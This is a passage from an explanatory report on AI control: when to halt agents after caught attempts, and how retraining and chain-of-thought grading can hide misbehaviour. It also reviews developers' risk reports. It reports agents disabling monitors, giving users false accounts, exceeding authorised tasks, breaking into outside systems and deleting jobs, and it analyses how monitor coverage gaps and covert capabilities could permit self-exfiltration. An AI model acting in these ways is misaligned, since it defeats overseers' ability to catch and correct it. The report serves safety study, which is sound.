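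**P(dangerous) = (0.01 × 0.99995) / (0.01 × 0.99995 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%**

Of 100,000 companies in this position, about 1,000 would have a dangerous model, and nearly all of those would find an attempt. About 99 of the 99,000 companies with a safe model would also find an attempt. So of the roughly 1,100 companies that find an attempt, about 1,000 would have a dangerous model.

The result depends on the starting estimate. If the company had initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 0.1%, the catch would raise that estimate to about 50%.

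The 91% also assumes that the company knows only that it found one or more attempts. The exact number can change the answer greatly, as can the monitor's recall:

| Attempts found in 10,000 tasks | Chance the model is dangerous if the monitor finds every attempt | If it finds one attempt in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 1 in a million | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 2 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A single caught attempt is more alarming when the monitor is weak than when it is strong. A dangerous model would make about ten attempts in 10,000 tasks. If a perfect monitor finds only one attempt in 10,000 tasks, the model is probably not that dangerous. But a safe model would be unlikely to make even one, so the company should suspect a true rate in between, perhaps one in 10,000. If the monitor finds only a tenth of attempts, one catch is what a dangerous model would be expected to produce.

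The company's next step depends on the harm each attempt could cause. If the attempts are wrongful refunds of $200, even the dangerous model is acceptable. Its attempt rate of 0.1% is a tenth of the company's 1% limit, and the refunds would cost about $10,000 a year. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a dangerous model has a 39% chance of causing one in the next 10,000 tasks, which take four days. Since the company is 91% sure that it has such a model, the overall risk for that period is about 36%.

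### The case for zero tolerance

When a company shuts down one misbehaving agent, the problem remains, because every other copy has the same disposition and may make the same attempt in the same situation. The safeguards that stopped this attempt may not stop the next one. This differs from dismissing a dishonest employee, which removes the problem because other employees have different characters.

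When a failure would be catastrophic, it also makes sense for the company to stop the model before it is sure the model is dangerous, even if the model probably isn't. Suppose a perfect monitor found exactly one attempt, so there is a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous. Running it for another four days would carry about a 0.18% risk of catastrophe, which is 18 times the company's limit for a whole year.

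A reckless shortcut is as good a reason to stop as deliberate sabotage, if other copies are likely to take the same shortcut.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* recommends that AI developers commit in advance to stop using a model they catch trying to escape. Once the model is in use, many people will oppose a shutdown, and customers' contracts may penalise the developer for interrupting service, so the paper suggests writing contracts that allow interruptions. Without such preparation, an operator can't rely on the 5.3% limit on risk that comes from stopping at the first catch.

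Redwood Research thinks it could be reasonable to deploy a model that the developer would shut down after one attempt, if the developer starts with a low estimate of the danger, such as 10%, and is likely to catch the model before it succeeds. Redwood accepts that such a developer may be wrong to deploy the model at all. It also values the evidence from a caught attempt, which could persuade governments to act and help researchers test whether a proposed remedy works.

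Redwood Research discusses cases with strong, direct evidence that a model is deliberately subverting its safeguards. Withdrawing a model after any attempt, including shortcuts and honest mistakes, would be a much stricter rule.

### The case for a rate

No system that does enough work will have a perfect record. Even the safe model in the example would have about a 10% chance of making an attempt in a year at the refund company. If 1,000 similar companies used it, they would see about 100 attempts a year. A rule that allowed no attempts would eventually make them withdraw the best model available, and they might replace it with a worse one.

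A zero rule also penalises companies for auditing more. If two companies run the same model and one audits ten times as many tasks, that company will find attempts about ten times as often and have to stop its agents much sooner. The other company will have fewer interruptions and may look safer.

Public records of incidents depend heavily on who chooses to disclose them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 came from recent Anthropic system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. A rule that punished every disclosure would give companies a reason to hide incidents, though the list doesn't show that any company has done so. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report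 exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use.

Supporters of a rate-based standard can also point out that many attempts are reckless shortcuts, which an operator can often prevent with clearer instructions or narrower permissions. But shortcuts and deception often go together. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases. The cases weren't a random sample, partly because METR picked the most interesting ones from its own tests, so that share is a poor estimate of how common deception is.

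### Choosing between the two standards

Zero tolerance is the better rule if the attempt could have been catastrophic, other copies are likely to repeat it, and the company has a safer alternative. Allowing a limited rate of attempts is better if the company can recover from each success, knows roughly how many attempts it misses, and can act before a sudden increase exhausts its reserves.

These conditions mostly favour zero tolerance for concentrated failures and a limit on the rate of diffuse ones. An attempt to copy the whole customer database to an outsider should trigger an immediate stop. If an agent tries to issue a wrongful $200 refund, the company should count the attempt and act when the count suggests that the rate has passed its limit.

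Zero tolerance can sometimes mean withdrawing the model only from dangerous tasks. If only 1,000 of the company's 1,000,000 tasks give agents access to the full database, it can end that access for every copy and let them continue with the other 999,000. Catching an attempt then disrupts little of the company's work, so its staff have less reason to avoid finding one. This works only if the company has identified every dangerous task and the agents can't regain access. If the attempt showed that they can get around such limits, the company should stop all of them.

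The company should also keep its response to the model separate from its judgement of the people who found the attempt. If an audit team's bonus depends on a low number of attempts, even a rate-based standard will discourage the team from looking for them.

### Whether attempts are independent accidents

The argument for zero tolerance rests on the assumption that one attempt is a sign of more to come. If attempts were isolated accidents, catching one would be much weaker evidence about the next task.

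Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail consistently or erratically. The research came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic and tested models available in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The researchers usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

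**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between tries. Suppose the correct refund is $100. A model that always pays $120 has only bias, while one that pays $80 half the time and $120 the other half has only variance, because its average is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

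Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

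Voting across several runs reduces the risk from erratic failures but not from a disposition the runs share. Suppose the refund company runs an agent three times on a proposed action and goes ahead only if at least two runs choose it. If each run has an independent 1% chance of choosing a harmful action, the vote cuts the risk to about 0.03%. If the model chooses the harmful action 82% of the time, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replica of the break-ins, the vote raises the risk to 91%.

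However, the study is only weak evidence that attempts are independent. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence measures only the make-up of a model's errors, so a highly capable model that makes very few errors could score as "incoherent" and still pursue its goals effectively. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models became more consistent or stayed the same. One of the researchers replied to the post, agreeing that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment and saying that the study covered only one aspect of coherence.

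The measure has a particular problem with rare harmful actions, because a high score mostly reflects their rarity. If a model takes such an action in a share *p* of its tries, the squared-error version of the formula gives a bias² of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. An action that occurs once in 1,000 tries scores 99.9%, whether the model slipped at random or deliberately acted in only one try. At the 82% rate in Anthropic's replica, the score is 18%.

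*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models, because a longer chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the method can't detect a model whose outputs slowly drift away from reality while remaining consistent with each other. Kinne founded a venture to detect such drift and so has a stake in this claim, but the drift would be a serious diffuse failure. Hägele and colleagues accept that they needed tasks with well-defined answers, which limits what they can say about hidden goals.

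Real incidents suggest that attempts are often related. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* reports that OpenAI listed four patterns of behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, including agents adopting goals from one another. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 may be more disposed to such actions, but comparing the models' rates would require knowing how many tests each one took.

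An operator can also investigate a caught attempt. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes tests for this, though its author hasn't yet tried them. Staff rerun the situation and remind the model of the relevant rule just before it acts. If it now behaves well, it had probably lost track of the rule during a long task. They can also rerun it with an explicit chance to ask for more information, to see whether the model had just failed to check for danger. If it still makes the attempt in both reruns, its judgement or values are more likely to be at fault. A model could behave well only because it recognises the rerun as a test, so a good result isn't enough reason to restore dangerous permissions.

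### What retraining can hide

Retraining a model to avoid the attempts that monitors caught may work, but the training examples leave out any attempts that nobody noticed. Reviewers' verdicts on research have the same limitation.

Suppose the refund company's model makes an attempt once in 1,000 tasks. Its developer retrains it on the caught attempts, which removes 95% of the kind that the monitor catches and none of the kind that it misses:

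| In 1,000,000 tasks | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Caught attempts | 900 | 45 |
| Successful attempts | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts that fail unnoticed | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of a success before the first catch | 5.3% | 53% |

The company would see 95% fewer attempts and might think the model is 20 times safer. But if the failures are diffuse, its losses would be the same as before. If one success would be catastrophic, stopping at the first catch would now offer little protection, because a success would be slightly more likely than a catch to come first.

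This example assumes that the model learns nothing about avoiding detection. Redwood Research warns that a model trained on its caught attempts might learn which safeguards the developer uses and which approaches fail. The remaining attempts could then become harder to catch. *CoT Monitoring* reports something similar in ordinary training: as OpenAI researchers scaled up training, agents found more complex ways to cheat that were harder to detect.

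Retraining might also work much better than in the table. If it reduced every kind of attempt by 95%, there would be two or three successes instead of 50. The monitor would still catch 45 attempts, so the company couldn't use that count to distinguish the two outcomes. It can get better evidence by leaving some types of caught attempt out of the retraining and checking whether the model has stopped making those too.

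OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* notes that Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's attempts as of Sol's, Astra would have made about as many attempts as Sol. The published figures don't show that this happened, but an operator should adjust for the monitor's recall before treating fewer flags as better behaviour.

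### When training grades the reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", can help staff work out whether a caught attempt was sabotage or a shortcut. But if training rewards depend on the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its score.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let AI graders see the reasoning of several recent models while scoring their work during part of training. It discovered the error after building a system to search past training runs for it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes what OpenAI found and how strong the evidence is.

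OpenAI found no easily measurable difference in the scores when graders could see the reasoning. Its measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

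Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised. But these checks could have missed a small effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those runs, and the grader penalized it each time, only about one training run in 67,000 would be affected. Even so, the training might be large enough for the model to learn to stop mentioning it. Redwood Research put the chance that training had suppressed such warnings at perhaps 3%.

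It also said that the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater loss would be of evidence about the model's disposition, which an operator needs most after catching an attempt. Later models trained on an affected model's outputs could inherit the problem.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. While it was training Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a technical error exposed about 8% of their reasoning to the reward system, and the company didn't notice for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A developer that retrains a model after catching it should therefore check that the new training can't reward the model for hiding its reasons.

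### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI has used all four responses. It paused internal access to its long-running model in July, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes broader action in August. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the account on August 18. The company said it acted because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

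During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It restarted work in stages, and many tasks remained paused until they met the new standard. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring staff to show that the alert is false is right for a concentrated failure, but half an hour may be too long. The refund company's agents complete about 57 tasks in that time. If the model were dangerous and an attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of a catastrophe while staff investigated would be about 0.3%, almost 30 times the yearly limit. An operator in that position should pause the agents before investigating.

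In September, OpenAI again halted training of its most powerful models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot (Digital Trends, *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*). Later that month, in a separate case, it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters there was "a trade-off" in safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The cancelled model was better than the existing one at writing and at completing complex jobs alone.

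According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI withdrew the model but plans to build later models on the same base, after looking for the cause of the behaviour and using training that rewards correct behaviour. Finding the cause first is sensible, because a model rewarded only for appearing honest in tests might learn to deceive more carefully. Better scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be weak evidence that a successor is safe, unless the successor also does well on tests not used in its training.

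On October 3 and 6, OpenAI agents doing routine internal coding work weakened the systems that monitor for misaligned behaviour. The agents ran on models that OpenAI had already released. In both cases, they considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later gave its user a false account of its actions. OpenAI detected each case the same day, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

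OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, and its systems didn't stop either run automatically. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* adds that the company had seen several other cases in which agents started new work with monitoring turned off.

A lower severity rating is understandable as a measure of the harm done, since neither case led to a break-in at another organisation, but it is harder to justify as a guide to what should happen next. An agent that disables a monitor can delay the detection of every later action, so an operator should stop the work first and decide on the severity afterwards. These cases also went further than those in METR's catalogue, where no agent had taken effective steps to disable a monitor.

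OpenAI says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. It is developing tests to find out whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. In the meantime, it has updated the automatic reviewer for its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also plans to require a safety argument for the monitoring of each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. That safeguard wouldn't depend on knowing why an agent had turned its monitor off.

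## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Anyone who approves a deployment, such as a company's board or a regulator, usually must rely on the developer's own argument that the remaining risk is low. Anthropic has published several such arguments since 2025, and a reviewer can learn a lot from how they changed as its models improved.

### An argument that relied on weakness

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) based its case on three claims. The model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, though it might do something clearly misaligned in rare cases.

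This evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable execution, but less about harms that a single action could cause. A model that makes an obvious error in one step out of 20 will complete a fifty-step plan only about 8% of the time, but a one-step plan 95% of the time. Of the nine routes to harm in the pilot, Anthropic was least able to rule out that the model would try to damage the company by leaking its secrets, which might take only one message. Anthropic also considered this route the furthest from a catastrophe.

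The number of steps doesn't determine whether a failure is concentrated or diffuse. A model might need many steps to copy itself out of the company, but the harm would come all at once. The pilot's evidence was therefore useful against some concentrated failures as well as diffuse ones.

METR reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was low. But an argument based on a model's weaknesses no longer holds when a stronger model arrives. When Anthropic finished the pilot in October 2025, it already had two newer models that the pilot didn't cover. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, so Anthropic could no longer rely on the claim about unreliability.

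### Six routes to harm

The April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, which splits risk into the chance of an attempt and the chance of success, considers six routes to harm. By the tests described earlier for classifying failures, the routes differ roughly as follows:

| Route | Harmful actions needed | Can the company recover afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing slightly worse work across much of the company's safety research | Many | Yes, by redoing the work, if anyone notices |
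| Undermining particular safety research projects | A few to many | Yes, until someone relies on the results |
| Hiding flaws in code for a future model to exploit | One or a few | Yes, until a model exploits them |
| Corrupting the training data of future models | One or a few | Yes, until the new model is in use and doing harm |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating independently | Several, ending in one decisive transfer | Probably not |
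| Running an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company | Several | Usually, because the company still controls the machines |

Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions these routes involved. Anthropic's argument therefore had to rest on the model's disposition and the company's monitoring and security, rather than on limits to the model's access.

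Anthropic claims that catching a small share of attempts can be enough for some routes to harm. This is plausible where the harm requires many attempts and one catch leads the company to stop them all. If reviewers recognise only 2% of deliberately weakened research results, they have an 87% chance of recognising at least one of 100 such results.

Diffuse underperformance may not look like sabotage even when a reviewer notices it. Researchers often produce weak results, so a reviewer who finds one will probably correct it and move on. An unauthorised copy of the model is much harder to mistake for ordinary work. The claim is therefore more convincing for repeated attempts to start such a copy than for underperformance, even though underperformance would give reviewers more chances to catch it.

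If a model that tries to copy its weights out of the company has a 2% chance of being caught, it has a 98% chance of succeeding. Anthropic accepts that after-the-fact monitoring doesn't suit actions it can't recover from, so a reviewer should focus on what would physically or technically block the transfer.

Anthropic's controls include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later report. Anthropic designed this level of protection to resist criminal groups and corporate spies, but explicitly not sophisticated insiders. A highly capable model that works inside the company all day is more like an insider than an outside thief. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the controls would stop the model itself, not just outside thieves.

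### How much a clean assessment proves

Much of the April argument depends on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research points out that this conclusion depends on how likely the tests were to expose a model that consistently pursued harmful goals.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% estimate that the model has such goals, and that a harmless model always passes the tests:

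| Chance that the tests expose a harmful model | Estimate that the model is harmful after it passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4.0% |

If the tests would expose only a fifth of harmful models, a pass barely lowers the estimated risk. Redwood Research doesn't consider current assessments critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be right, but then the reassurance comes mainly from the estimate made before testing. The tests will have to provide more of the reassurance once a model is capable enough to make that estimate worrying.

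Anthropic's starting estimate relied partly on experience with earlier models. The company argued that if any of them had consistently pursued harmful goals, warning signs would have appeared during heavy use. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It didn't think these errors created significant risks at this level of capability, but said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

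### Adding up the expected harm

The next full assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is more formal. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. It adds two routes to the earlier six: undermining research at other AI companies and undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic calculates risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides the misalignment that could arise by accident into three kinds. Some is already known, such as the tendency to work around restrictions. Some might be unknown and pervasive, which means it would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of tasks. The rest might be unknown and appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the calculation is:

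**expected harm = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

Anthropic gives verbal ratings for these quantities rather than numbers. The numbers below are invented, and harm is a percentage of a full catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
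| Known | 100% | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, in particular circumstances | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.006% |
| **Total** | | | | **0.059%** |

In this example, 85% of the risk comes from pervasive misalignment, although it is the least likely kind to exist. If its probability were 3% instead of 1%, the total would almost triple. Halving the unprevented share of harm from known misalignment would reduce the total by less than 3%. The reviewer should therefore find out which row contributes most before spending time on the others.

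Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and says that if it does exist, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The commentator thezvi rejects this second claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that such misalignment would already have gone undetected through training and testing, so we would have little reason to trust the remaining safeguards. If the table assumed that safeguards prevent none of these catastrophes instead of half, its total would almost double.

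thezvi also doubts that it helps much to separate pervasive misalignment from the kind that depends on circumstances. The relevant circumstance might be that the model feels sure nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. A model could then behave well in almost every task and badly in the few that matter.

The calculation also has to include harm by routes that Anthropic didn't list and harm from misalignment that somebody created on purpose. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as low, and thezvi notes that the overall risk therefore can't be rated below "low".

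Routes to harm that Anthropic didn't list are harder to assess. Anthropic argues that its eight routes are sufficient, but it chose its safeguards with those routes in mind. thezvi compares this to testing a system on the examples used to build it. A fairer test would be to ask outsiders who haven't seen the list to suggest routes to harm, then check how the safeguards handle them.

### From "very low" to "low"

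In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August, the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", one step worse. Anthropic later said the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The most important evidence was the 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They came from ten of the 122 runs (about 8%) of one challenge, in which the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its report on August 14.

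According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution. This was sensible, because a company that has just seen its models do something surprising should trust its argument less. But it also suggests that the argument can't reliably distinguish between the two ratings, so a reviewer shouldn't treat either as a measurement.

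Anthropic's February rating included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but its August rating excluded honest mistakes. The August rating was worse despite covering fewer harms, so the change may understate how much Anthropic's view of the risk had worsened. An operator that counts mistakes as attempts would need to add them back to the August rating.

Verbal ratings are also hard to compare with a limit. Anthropic is mainly concerned with actions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is otherwise 1%, and the model has a 1% chance of taking an action that raises it by half. The added risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000. If the model's chance is 5%, the added risk is 1 in 4,000. Many people would call both 1% and 5% low, but only 1% keeps the added risk within the limit of 1 in 10,000 used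 in earlier examples. The limit for a global catastrophe would need to be much stricter.

### The chain for reversible harm

Anthropic's August argument about reversible harm has four links. It applies to use inside the company and leaves out diffuse underperformance, for which Anthropic makes a separate case. If a model took actions that could lead to a catastrophe:

1. It would probably try repeatedly.
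2. Many of the attempts would probably happen on systems that Anthropic monitors.
3. The monitors would probably detect at least one.
4. Anthropic would probably then stop the harm.

Each step sounds reasonable, but all four have to hold. Suppose their probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69**

The chain would fail 31% of the time, even though no single link fails more than 10% of the time. It takes very strong links to make a strong chain:

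| Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain holds | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 76% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 95% | 81% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |
| 99.75% | 99% | 1% |

If "probably" means 70% in each step, the conclusion is probably false. Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm of this kind is "likely to be mitigated", which is consistent with 69%. But a reviewer who remembers four confident steps may assume a much higher probability.

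The overall risk is lower than 31%, because the model may never take such actions. If the chance that it will do so this year is 1%, the risk is about 0.31%, which is 31 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. To stay within the limit with this chain, the developer would need to show that the chance of such actions is below about 1 in 3,100.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. A developer can easily get this wrong by asking a different team for each probability. The monitoring team might report that it detects 95% of bad behaviour across all the work it reads. But the calculation should use the share of this model's attempts that the team would detect on the systems where the model makes them, which could be much lower.

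Anthropic can't count on repeated attempts when harm is irreversible, since one success may be enough. It argues that such harm would most likely come from a model copying itself out or running an unauthorised copy inside the company, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in either case. thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm. A reviewer should give this part of the argument the most attention, because it covers the concentrated failures and can't use the strongest point in the chain's favour.

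### If the model can act covertly

The August argument depends heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. A model that had them could wait for one good opportunity, choose an unmonitored system and disguise what it did, which would weaken three links at once. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail.

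The evidence for the claim is that the models do badly in tests of the relevant skills. They struggle to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning, to disguise their actions and to act only at carefully chosen moments. thezvi accepts that the claim is probably true for now but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide its skill. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

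A small doubt about this assumption can matter more than large improvements elsewhere. Suppose each link has a 99% chance of holding for an ordinary model but only a 50% chance for a covert one:

| | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 96% |
| Covert model | 6% |
| 10% chance that the model is covert | 87% |

The 10% doubt more than triples the chance of failure, from 4% to 13%. Even if Anthropic made every link perfect for ordinary models, the chain would still fail about 9% of the time. Finding better evidence about covert capabilities would do more good than improving the links.

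The 10% should also be the chance that a model is covert *if it is trying to cause harm*. That chance may be higher than for models in general, since a model with no harmful aims has less reason to hide its abilities. An average across ordinary tests could therefore make the chain look stronger than it is.

### Gaps in coverage

Anthropic's monitors read all of some kinds of internal work but only a small sample of others. Sampling makes sense when money is short, but it greatly increases the number of attempts needed for the third link to hold:

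| Share of work that the monitor reads | Attempts needed for a 95% chance that it reads at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

These figures assume that the monitor picks its sample at random and recognises every attempt it reads. If it recognises only half of them, the figures roughly double. A model that tries "repeatedly" might make five attempts, which would be enough for a monitor that reads most of the work to catch it, but far too few for one that reads 0.1%. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind the worse rating happened where coverage was limited.

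Some work isn't monitored at all. In one case in the August report, an employee whose use of AI wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents, which were also unmonitored and had their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted many computing jobs.

Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. If the agent had copied something instead, Anthropic might not have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

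A reviewer should ask what share of the opportunities for harm is monitored, as well as what share of all work. Suppose a company monitors 99% of its agents' work, but the remaining 1% includes half of the tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If attempts are equally likely in each of these dangerous tasks, monitoring will cover only half of the attempts on average.

### Detection without recognition

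An alert is useful only if someone understands what it means. Anthropic's models sometimes work around restrictions to finish a task, and the company tolerates some of this. thezvi doubts that the early signs of something worse would look different enough from this accepted behaviour for staff to recognise them.

Suppose staff see 100 minor workarounds a month and an agent begins probing for a way to copy itself out. The monitor may flag the probing correctly, but if staff treat it as another minor workaround, the third link holds and the fourth fails. Planted cases, which can show whether auditors are paying attention, would also help here if the developer measured how many led to an effective response.

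Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real outside systems only when it searched old transcripts after the events at OpenAI. This gives some reason to doubt that the company would notice a dangerous pattern in time, a doubt thezvi raises.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often respond to gaps in their safeguards by adding more. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines when this works by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven ways they can fail, to see how far the techniques' weaknesses overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one.

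The safeguards in a risk report can also share a weakness. Tests of the model's behaviour, monitors that read its reasoning and evidence from earlier models all become much weaker if models can hide what they are doing. A reviewer can look for shared weaknesses by making a table with the safeguards as rows and the ways they could fail as columns, then marking which safeguards each failure would affect. Any column with marks in most rows is a weakness that most of the safeguards share.

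Safeguards can share a very ordinary weakness, such as a single setting. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic lost the evidence that they were off.

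Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The gap concerned people misusing a model, but a single setting could just as easily disable a monitor that watches for a model attempting harm, along with its alerts. A developer can reduce this danger by having a separate system send a known bad example through each safeguard every day and raise an alarm if no flag comes back.

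Outside testing can also reveal problems that a developer has missed. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Since one person found several in three weeks, there are probably others, and the probabilities in the chain should allow for them.

### Who sets the limit

A risk estimate can't show that a deployment is acceptable until someone has chosen a limit to compare it with. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define their risk acceptance criteria in advance and justify them. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under those criteria. The criteria have to be measurable, but each developer writes its own.

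A developer can also rewrite its criteria later. In August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps with novel biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold can turn out to be badly worded. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to disregard the result. A reviewer should therefore check a model against both the old and new criteria, and ask what the company knew when it changed them.

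METR has questioned both the arguments and the thresholds. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

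A risk can be low even if the developer's argument that it is low is weak. The reviewer may then approve the current model but should not accept the same argument for the next one.

### Who checks the argument

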